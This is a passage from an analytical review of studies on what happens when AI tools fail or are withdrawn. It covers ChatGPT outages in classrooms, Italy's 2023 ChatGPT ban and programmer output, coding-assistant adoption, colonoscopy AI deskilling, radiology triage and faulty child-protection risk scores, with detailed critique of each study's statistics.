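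The larger figure is more trustworthy if outages strongly changed ChatGPT use. The usual measure of this is the first-stage F-statistic, which by a common rule of thumb should be at least 10. Lehmann and colleagues report 13.91 for current similarity but only 5.60 for cumulative similarity, which matters most here. These statistics also seem to test every variable in the equation together, including working time and copying from classmates. The p-values for the outages alone imply F-statistics of about 8 and 10, which are borderline, so any other effect of outages on grades could badly distort the estimate.

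### Other ways an outage could affect grades

Some of the link between outages and less ChatGPT-like code could run backwards, with students meeting more downtime because they were working without ChatGPT. The researchers measured how outages overlapped with the time between a student's first and last submission. A student who pastes in a correct answer from ChatGPT and submits it once has practically zero overlap with any outage, while a student who struggles with the same question for two days may well run into one.

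Lehmann and colleagues control for the time between submissions, which should remove much of this problem. But they assume that each extra minute has the same effect, whether a student spends ten minutes on a question or leaves it overnight. An outage can also lengthen that time if the student waits for ChatGPT to come back. A student who waits before making a first submission counts as unaffected.

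An outage also takes ChatGPT away from classmates, who then have fewer good answers to share. The researchers account for this by measuring how similar each answer is to other students' code, though that would miss help a friend gave by explaining the problem. The later grades come from homework that students could again do with ChatGPT, so they don't isolate what students could do unaided.

The same paper reports two laboratory experiments that avoid these problems. Students were randomly assigned to spend 45 minutes learning Python with or without a chatbot, and then took a test without it. Neither experiment, one with 107 students and the other with 69, found a significant overall effect on learning.

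The laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copy and paste in the first experiment but not in the second. With copy and paste working, students with the chatbot asked it for about three more solutions each and got through 1.7 more practice questions, but they solved 1.4 fewer test questions than their progress would have predicted. In the second experiment, students sent 42% of their requests for a solution before attempting the question.

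Copying seems to have let them cover more topics while understanding each one less. The loss of understanding would have mattered more on the Dutch courses, where students had three days and speed mattered little. This makes the harm in the classroom study more believable, though the estimate of 0.18 may well be too large.

### Two studies of Italy's ban

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 cut off professional programmers as well as students. Two teams studied the ban using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. On GitHub, a "commit" is a saved set of changes, a "pull request" is a proposal to add changes to a project, and an "issue" is a reported bug or suggestion.

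Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked at the days just before and after the ban began. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers through the whole ban and for four weeks after it. They reached opposite conclusions about beginners:

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | About 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal |
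| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Main measure of output | Whether someone produced anything that day | Commits, pull requests and new projects per week |
| Effect of the ban on everyone | No significant change | 6.4% fall |
| Who counts as less experienced | Accounts opened in 2017 or later, about half | The newest quarter of accounts |
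| Effect on the less experienced | 8% rise | 15.2% fall |

In Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, less experienced Italian programmers produced something on about 23% of days, and the ban raised this by roughly two percentage points. The evidence for this rise is modest, but there is stronger evidence that projects accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. Across all programmers, the only significant change was a drop of about a third in the number of issues they closed.

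Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise. They cite research by Kabir and colleagues (2024), in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They add that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi and colleagues find that beginners lost the most output, while the most experienced quarter lost none. Overall output returned to normal once the ban ended, though beginners still seemed about 8% below their earlier level.

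Bonabi and colleagues also report that access to ChatGPT increases "knowledge sharing" by 9.6%, measured by how often people review others' code, open issues or join discussions. But the 9.6% is the rise from the weeks before the ban to the weeks after it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. If ChatGPT made people share more, sharing should have fallen during the ban, but it did not change significantly. Much of the rise also comes from the third week after access returned, when sharing was 21% higher than just before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for helping others, but it would have done that before the ban as well.

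The study measures skill by the number of programming languages a person uses for the first time. This number fell by 8.4% during the ban, which is significant only at the looser 10% level. The fall was 15.2% among programmers of intermediate experience, and largest for specialised languages such as Solidity, which is used to write blockchain contracts. But someone who has ChatGPT write a program in Solidity may learn very little, as Anthropic's coding-skills trial found with an unfamiliar code library. The fall shows that ChatGPT helped people work in new languages, but not how much they learned.

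### Why the two studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues' weekly figures don't support their argument that four days is too short to see the effects of losing ChatGPT. Compared with the last week before the ban, Italian output was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% lower in the second, 0.7% lower in the third and 7.4% lower in the fourth. The first week covers all four of Kreitmeir and Raschky's days after the ban, so a longer wait can't be the main explanation. The fourth week included a national holiday on Tuesday 25 April. Bonabi and colleagues control for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off.

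The choice of baseline matters more. Averaging the weekly figures gives a fall of 6.4% against all eight earlier weeks, but only about 4% against the last four. The eight-week baseline is higher because it includes the first two weeks of the data, in early and mid-February, when Italian output relative to the comparison countries was about 6% higher than just before the ban. None of these early differences is significant.

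The studies also measure different things. Commits make up about 90% of the output in Bonabi and colleagues' Italian data, so a programmer who makes one commit a day instead of five has a much lower output. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure counts a day as active whether it has one commit or five. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, however, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they use counts.

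Differences between the participants may explain more. Someone who opened an account in 2018 is "less experienced" in one study but probably not a beginner in the other. Kreitmeir and Raschky also leave out weekends, when students and hobbyists may do much of their programming. The ban could have helped people with a few years' experience and harmed beginners, though neither study tests this directly.

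Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, jumped in the days after the ban. Many companies forbid such tools on work computers, so programmers at home probably found it easier to get round the ban. Bonabi and colleagues try to avoid this problem by looking only at the first week, when they assume few people had a VPN, but the jump in searches makes that assumption doubtful. Still, VPN use can't make a loss from the ban look like a gain.

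Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed and was still available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues compare projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They conclude that few people switched. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but switching would also make output fall less in the supported languages.

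For programmers as a whole, the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kreitmeir and Raschky's confidence interval for the first days runs from a 4% fall in output to a 9% rise, and Bonabi and colleagues' interval for the first week runs from a 14% fall to a 1% fall. A fall of 2% or 3% would fit both, although the studies measure output differently. The results for less experienced programmers can't be reconciled in this way.

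Randomised trials suggest that beginners do worse without AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments, covering 4,867 developers in total, in which companies gave a random subset an assistant that suggests code. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. But a suggested line of code is easier to check than a whole program written by a chatbot, so beginners might still have been better off without ChatGPT in early 2023.

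### What happens when programmers adopt AI gradually

ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, so programmers had little time to become dependent on it. The ban's effect should therefore be close in size to the benefit of adopting ChatGPT. Studies of adoption can track that benefit for longer and also measure the effect on colleagues who have to check the extra code.

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied the early version of Copilot, which GitHub released to a limited group in June 2021. It officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript but not Java or C++. The researchers compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in supported languages with 1,095 in other languages, from a year before the release to a year after. They couldn't see who used Copilot, so they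 estimated the effect of having it available.

Projects in supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code but only about 4% more commits and pull requests. Rework, measured by commits added to a pull request after submission, rose by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests. This suggests that the new code needed slightly more correction, though developers may also have made more changes because it had become easier to do so.

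The claim in the title is based on "core" contributors, the quarter who had made the most commits before Copilot. Their commits fell by 19% and their code reviews rose by 6.5%. The paper also reports a fall of 42.9% relative to other contributors, but this is an arithmetic error, because the coefficient of −0.357 on a logarithmic scale means a fall of 30%.

Xu and colleagues argue that experienced developers had less time to write code because they were reviewing other people's AI-assisted work. That is hard to believe as a full explanation. A typical core contributor had been making 976 commits and 166 reviews a year, so the changes amount to about 185 fewer commits and 11 more reviews. The extra reviews would explain the whole drop in commits only if each review took as long as 17 commits.

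Regression to the mean is one possible explanation. People chosen for an unusually busy or quiet year tend to move back toward their usual level of activity the next year, with or without Copilot. The 43.5% increase in commits among the least active quarter is consistent with this. A comparison with equally busy people working in unsupported languages would remove the effect, but the researchers' main equation has no term for how those people changed. The evidence for extra rework doesn't have this weakness, because it compares whole projects.

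### More code but few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers and three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone and return a pull request.

Developers often adopt a tool when they are starting a busy project, which would make any tool look good. Demirer and colleagues therefore match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They use the previous year because many developers who seem not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately. The table shows the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

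| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents, their own work only | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not measured |

A release is a version of the software that people can install, so it is closer than a line of code to what users care about. With all three generations together, commits rise by about 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four online stores for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

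Some of these gains may still reflect busy periods. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run on any computer. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker may really make people more productive, but if the whole increase came from timing, autocomplete's 36% would shrink to about 13%. The 109% for interactive agents would still be large. The figures for releases come from a minority of developers, because the method only works for people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption.

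Demirer and colleagues explain the small rise in releases with a model in which each stage of the work combines code from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. The two are hard to substitute for each other. If the amount of code changes by a factor A and human effort stays the same, their estimate of how hard implies that the output of the next stage changes by a factor of

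[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because nobody has time to review it all.

The same formula implies that halving the amount of code cuts output by 39%, nearly twice the gain from doubling it. A team that has forgotten how to write code by hand, or has let go of the people who could, could therefore lose more in a long outage than it gained by adopting AI. A short outage might do almost no harm, since reviewers would still have a queue of finished code to work through. The number of releases that month might not change, even if commits fell sharply on the afternoon of the outage.

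### How far the 2023 results apply to coding agents

Before they lost ChatGPT in 2023, the students and programmers had to copy its code into their own programs and run it themselves. People had tried to build agents, but the models weren't capable enough to support them. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that the best model of the time resolved only 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. Today's agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

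Kreitmeir and Raschky's result for less experienced programmers is therefore a poor guide to the present. If those programmers did better without ChatGPT because half its answers were wrong, that advantage should have shrunk as the answers improved. The small overall loss in Italy also probably understates what programmers would lose now. Interactive agents raise commits by about three times as much as autocomplete does, and the gains can change within months. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on commits among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code rose sharply after the company released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

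Outages also affect programmers who use agents differently from those who used early chatbots. A programmer who lost a chatbot in 2023 still had code they had put together themselves. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, the early chatbots saved time mainly in languages a programmer already knew. Someone who uses an agent to build software in a language they can't read may be unable to fix it until the agent is available again, though Bonabi and colleagues' measure would record them as having gained a skill.

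The classroom results may hold up better as AI improves, because students can miss out on practice however good the AI is. Better answers could make the problem worse, since they leave fewer errors for students to find and fix. The laboratory students asked for more solutions once they could copy and paste them, and an agent that writes directly into the file removes the need to do even that.

Demirer and colleagues measure the benefit of adopting agents, not the effect of losing them. Wu's study of Ethereum developers comes closer to measuring that loss because it covers outages in 2025 and 2026. Releases of new trading bots fell much further on the day of a long outage than output did in any week of Italy's ban. But some of those releases were probably only delayed, and the developers work in an unusual area of programming.

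## Hospital failures and unassisted work after AI

Hospital outages seldom meet the condition that nothing else fails at the same time as the AI. Many hospitals build decision tools into an electronic record system that also stores test results, sends orders and tracks who is waiting, so when that system goes down, staff lose all of these at once. A programmer who loses an AI agent can still open the code, but a doctor in a hospital outage may also have lost the patient's records.

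### Four days without records in a Swedish county

In November 2017, the three emergency hospitals of a Swedish county with 457,000 inhabitants lost their electronic records for a total of 96 hours. The county had planned a 44-hour software update, but the servers were too weak for the new version and the system broke down. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, who wrote *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (2019), were already studying the emergency departments because of the planned update.

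Staff rated their workload from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 4 or more as high. The table shows each department with the records working and then without them:

| | Linköping (trauma centre) | Norrköping (urban) | Motala (rural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of high workload | 28.5% → 38.4% | Not collected | 22.9% → 41% |
| Median stay | 3 h 56 min → 4 h 15 min | 3 h 34 min → 4 h 50 min | 2 h 47 min → 2 h 51 min |
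| Patients per bed | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.71 → 1.59 | 0.45 → 0.47 |
| Patients admitted to hospital | 26.4% → 24.2% | 28.0% → 25.2% | 23% → 24.7% |
| Replacement for the patient list | Shared spreadsheet | None | Whiteboard |
| Extra staff | Team of three | One doctor, daytime | One doctor, daytime |

Norrköping has no workload ratings because the breakdown left its staff too busy to collect them. Patients' stays also lengthened most there, and it was the only department with nothing to replace the on-screen list of patients. Wretborn and colleagues suspect that the spreadsheet, the whiteboard and the extra staff protected the other two departments. That is plausible, but Motala's small size may also have helped, because staff there can see most of their patients at a glance.

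Norrköping's crowding figure of 1.59 patients per bed looks too high. Its 409 patients arrived over 96 hours, or about 4.3 an hour. If each had stayed the typical 4.8 hours, about 21 would have been there at any time, or 0.7 for each of the 29 beds. A figure of 1.59 would require an average stay of nearly 11 hours. Either some patients stayed far longer than is typical, or staff working on paper recorded departures late.

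The share of patients admitted to hospital, the closest thing to a measure of decisions, did not change significantly. But at Linköping, for example, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of 2. Doctors could also have admitted the same share of patients while choosing the wrong ones, and the study has no data on how patients fared afterwards.

These results do not show how much an algorithm's advice is worth, because decision support was only one part of the system that failed. The system also held the records, orders and medication lists, and losing those would have slowed staff even if the software had never given any advice. All three hospitals lost the system together, so none could serve as a comparison. Wretborn and colleagues do not claim to have measured the causal effect of even the whole breakdown.

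### Hospitals in the CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning US hospitals' internet services every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they could see which services stopped responding (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025).

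Researchers found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, they classed 239 as directly relevant to patient care, including access to health records, scans and fetal monitoring. More than half of the 1,098 were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

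The timing of this outage is close to ideal for a natural experiment, because the security company's mistake was unrelated to how ill each hospital's patients were. But hospitals that lost decision support probably also lost records or test results. Even hospitals whose own computers kept working may have struggled, since large laboratory companies had delays that day.

The scans show whether a service answered over the internet, but not whether a hospital kept its records running internally or whether doctors made worse decisions. Researchers could link the scans to patients' outcomes and compare disrupted hospitals with the rest, but that would estimate the effect of losing much of a hospital's computing. To estimate an algorithm's value, they need a case in which only the algorithm stops.

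### Colonoscopy on days without AI

Colonoscopy provides cases of doctors working without AI after having used it. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected polyps on the screen, and a clinic can switch it off without changing anything else. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

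*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the software then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

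The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734).

If the patients were alike throughout, these rates give all three parts of the outage identity. Switching the AI off lowered detection by 2.9 points (25.3 − 22.4), and dependence was 6 points (28.4 − 22.4), so the benefit of adoption was −3.1 points. A clinic that compared only its days with and without AI would have thought the software useful, although its doctors had found adenomas more often before they had it.

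Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. That could have happened only if the doctors in the unassisted groups had also been using AI. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that researchers would have to check each trial for this.

The US Veterans Health Administration avoided the problem in its rollout, randomly choosing 42 facilities to receive a similar system while 97 others went without. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The difference-in-differences estimate of the benefit of adoption is therefore 4.9 percentage points. The rollout couldn't measure dependence on the AI, because nobody took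 the devices away. The agency has since decided to buy them for all its facilities, which will leave no comparison group.

### Why detection may have fallen in Poland

The American result makes the Polish rate with AI look suspiciously low. If the software also helped in Poland, detection with AI should have been above 28.4%, but it was lower. Perhaps patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. In that case, doctors who had never used AI might have achieved a rate close to 22.4% with those patients.

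The mix of patients probably changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists for diagnostic procedures. The median age in procedures without AI fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, but the share of men rose, which should raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and whether patients had alarm symptoms left the estimated fall in detection almost unchanged. However, the reason for the procedure was unknown for 37% of patients, and the analysis could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

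Doctors may also have been busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggests that fatigue or lack of time could have lowered detection. But these totals leave out the screening procedures that the extra work replaced, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the totals suggest.

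The way the centres collected their data may also explain some of the increase. They contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 procedures from before AI. The paper says it included every eligible procedure, but such similar numbers suggest that each centre had a target of 200. The study also has no record of how long doctors spent looking for polyps as they withdrew the camera, so it can't show whether they were rushing.

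The study also had no centre that never got AI, so a seasonal change or some other trend could have caused the fall. Detection fell unevenly, from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial rate but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre with the lowest. Without the highest-rate centre, the overall fall is 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Regression to the mean could explain why the highest-rate centre fell furthest, but it is a weaker explanation for the average fall because the researchers didn't choose the centres for their high rates.

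Another possible explanation for the fall is that staff steered certain patients towards days without AI. Zhou says it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned. But moving patients between days can't change the overall rate. Doctors found adenomas in 331 of the 1,382 later procedures with and without AI, or 24.0%. That is 4.5 points below the earlier rate (confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 8.3), even though more than half of those procedures used AI. So sorting patients by day can explain only a small part of the fall.

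The average number of adenomas found in patients who had at least one barely changed, from 1.91 to 1.92. It would probably have fallen if doctors were overlooking more adenomas, whereas a stable average is what one would expect if fewer patients had adenomas at all. The margin of error is too wide to tell which explanation is right. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change either.

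Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise the automated part of the task less and focus more on other parts. They recommend regular practice with the AI off. In reply, Budzyń's team described its study as "hypothesis-generating". Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

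### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was completely removed. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The trial measured the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, judging its size by eye against an instrument.

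| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven less experienced doctors (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. After losing it, neither group did significantly worse than before adopting it.

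For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A fall that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one would fit both studies.

The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement, from finding polyps in 31.9% of procedures to 36.3%, comes mostly from a change in which of them did the procedures. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, and as a group they had found fewer polyps from the start. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of procedures before AI and 38.8% after it.

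These doctors were also gaining experience. The last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and without AI they might have improved a good deal in that time. A flat result could therefore hide some harm that ordinary learning cancelled out. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), has the same weakness. Half of a hospital's examination rooms had AI for three years, and the study found no decline in the rooms without it, but doctors could have improved for many reasons in that time.

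Both the Polish and the Norwegian results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. If so, averaging over a whole phase of 100 or more procedures would dilute the harm. Comparing each doctor's first weeks without AI with their later weeks without it would test this.

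AI may also have had little effect on the experienced Norwegians. They found no more polyps with it than without it, perhaps because they paid it little attention. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss any loss of skill at spotting them. Neither study found clear harm for larger or more dangerous growths.

### Busy hours and quiet hours

The same tool can be worth far more at some times of day than at others, so the timing of an outage affects how useful the tool appears. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied software that looks for blood clots in chest scans and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologists' queue. They measured the time from the end of a scan to the first report, for patients who did have a clot:

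| | Before AI | With AI | Time saved (confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekdays, 8:00 to 17:00 | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) |

The software saves time by shortening the wait for a radiologist, so it can save very little when there is hardly any queue. In a simple queue, the average wait is

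wait = P × s / [k(1 − ρ)]

where s is the time needed to read a scan, k is the number of radiologists, ρ is the share of their time they spend reading, and P is the chance that all of them are busy when a scan arrives.

Thompson and colleagues estimate that a typical scan took 6.15 minutes to read and assume that three radiologists were working. During working hours, a scan arrived every 2.17 minutes. The radiologists were busy 94.5% of the time, the probability that a scan had to wait (P) was about 0.90, and the average wait was about 33 minutes. At other times, a scan arrived every 3.19 minutes. This reduced the work by only about a third, but it cut the average wait to 2.4 minutes.

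The software catches about 91% of clots. If radiologists read the scans it flags immediately, it should save an average of about 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at other times. The researchers' own simulation gave 29.6 and 2.1 minutes.

The theory is important here because the measurements alone are inconclusive. The two savings differ by 19 minutes, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 41 minutes. The study also compares different years, and it leaves out almost a third of the scans because their recorded times put the end of the report before the scan. It does not show whether faster reports helped patients.

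Going by the measured savings, if the software failed on a Monday morning, reports on patients with clots would take about 22 minutes longer. If it failed at night, the delay would be about 3 minutes, and a study of that outage could easily conclude that the software was useless. About 35% of scans arrive in working hours, so a week-long outage would delay these reports by an average of about 10 minutes. A hospital that wants to measure the software's overall value needs data from outages at all hours, weighted by how many scans arrive in each.

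Extra staff can also hide the effect. In the simulation, the software saves almost no time when a fourth radiologist is on duty during working hours. If a hospital calls in an extra radiologist whenever the software fails, as Linköping's emergency department called in an extra team, its records may show almost no delay, even though the outage cost the hospital the radiologist's pay.

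## Wrong and missing risk scores in child protection

Two accidents in American child protection affected only a risk score, whereas staff often lose several things at once when a hospital's computers fail. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault gave hotline workers wrong scores until early 2019. In a county in the western United States, a technical limit let screening teams see scores only in the morning.

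### How workers screen a report

Child protection agencies in the US receive about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children, according to Grimon and Mills. They investigate roughly half of these calls. A child can die if an agency closes a report it should have investigated, while a needless investigation burdens and stigmatizes the family.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe how Allegheny County uses a risk score to screen child protection calls. A worker takes the call, looks up the family in the county's records and writes a report, which takes 25 to 35 minutes. The score appears once the worker has entered the details. The worker then recommends closing the report, sending someone to check whether an investigation is needed, or opening an investigation. Pennsylvania requires an investigation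 whenever the caller alleges abuse, so studies of the score leave those calls out and cover mainly suspected neglect.

The tool has one model that predicts placement outside the home and another that predicts repeat calls to the hotline. Both score every child in the report from 1 to 20, where 20 is the riskiest twentieth. The worker sees only the highest score across both models and all the children. If two siblings score 4 and 9 for placement and 6 and 13 for another call, the family's score is 13. Taking the highest score helps explain why the average was about 13 rather than 10.5, the midpoint of the scale. If any child scores 18 or more for placement, a flag makes investigation the default.

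A high score could mean that a child was likely to enter foster care, or only that someone was likely to call about the child again. The county later dropped the model that predicted repeat calls because a high score from it might not reflect serious abuse or neglect, as its Department of Human Services explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

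### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Because of a fault, the software that fetched the family's history sometimes returned zero for things that were in the records, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Workers did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the tool's launch.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their 2022 follow-up covers 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in only 22%. Most errors were small, with 10% of cases off by more than five points. The flag was less reliable. It was missing for 1,958 of the 2,849 families that should have had it (69%), and 41 families had it by mistake.

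The corrected scores are also an imperfect standard. Records change as a case develops, for instance when workers identify a different adult as the suspected abuser, so some of the differences come from later information rather than the fault.

Workers relied on more than the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated families that should have had the flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. These investigations often found a reason for concern. Within the 11-to-15 group, the county provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

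De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that low scores did not mislead workers into closing serious cases. But workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. The files of families whose scores were too low contained more cause for concern, so workers who read only the files would have made the same pattern of decisions. Workers did not ignore the tool completely, since their decisions changed when the county introduced it.

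A better test compares families with the same corrected score but different displayed scores. If low scores mislead workers, workers should investigate fewer of the families whose displayed score was too low. In the 2022 follow-up, workers investigated more of these families, with odds about 1.7 times those for families whose displayed score was correct. A low score is unlikely to make a worker more worried, so these families must have differed in some other way. Their investigations were also much more likely to lead to services or a reopened case.

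The fault did not affect families at random, so it fails the basic requirement for a natural experiment. The software could wrongly return zero only for families that had something on record. De-Arteaga and colleagues could also predict the errors from the case data much better than by guessing.

One way to check this would be to apply the same fault to calls from 2015, when workers had no scores. If workers investigated the same kinds of families at rates of 60% and 30% even then, the difference would not be evidence of how people handle a wrong score. Nobody has been able to run this check because neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault.

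### When the score was too high

Workers may find it harder to resist a score that is too high, because they have to decide that a family is less dangerous than it looks. They investigated 66% of all families with a flag on the screen, but 57% of those whose flag was a mistake. This difference could easily be chance, since there were only 41 mistaken flags and it amounts to about four families, but it might also mean that workers recognized some of the mistakes.

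The follow-up compares cases flagged by mistake with similar unflagged cases. Workers seem to have followed the mistaken flags. They were more likely to investigate the flagged families, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. The difference in investigation rates did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance.

The two comparisons are compatible, because workers may have overridden mistaken flags a little more often than correct ones while still investigating some families they would otherwise have left alone. A worker who follows a flag doesn't need a supervisor's permission and won't be blamed if the child is harmed.

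### What helped workers compensate

Workers still had the caller's account and the county's records system, neither of which the fault affected. The records system showed the family's history correctly, so anyone who opened the file could see the earlier reports that the score had missed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience may also have helped, since many workers had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. They add that the tool showed a score without explaining it. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have noticed a zero where the file showed five earlier reports, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file.

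To test whether experience mattered, Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior workers, who had each handled at least 300 reports both before and after the launch, with 16 junior workers who started after it. The juniors' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point in the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in a junior's chance of investigating, and 0.8 percentage points in a senior's. But both groups seemed to compensate equally well for wrong scores. In cases without a flag, seniors were 14 percentage points more likely to investigate if the displayed score was too low than if it was correct, and juniors were 15 points more likely.

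This is weak evidence against dependence on the tool. People who had never done the job without it did as well as those who had, but the margin of error allows a true difference of about five points in either direction, and juniors could have learned from the seniors around them. The 14 and 15 points may also mostly reflect how risky the families were. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of maltreatment, so they studied patterns in decisions, not whether the decisions were right.

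Seniors also investigated more families overall. At a typical score of 13, their investigation rate was about 6 percentage points higher than the juniors', after adjusting for the details of the case. Supervisors told the researchers they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain some of the gap.

### Did the fault cause a racial gap?

At the same displayed score, workers investigated reports about black children more often than those about white children. Cheng and Chouldechova attribute this gap partly to the fault, which inflated scores more often for white children. For example, a displayed score of 12 might correspond to a true score of 10 for a white family and 14 for a black one.

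The table shows how many percentage points higher the investigation rate was for black children:

| | Same displayed score | Also adjusting for whether the score was too high or too low | Adjusting instead for case details, month and supervisor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| During the fault (December 2016 to July 2018) | 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| After the repair (February to December 2019) | 5.5 | Not applicable | 0.7 |

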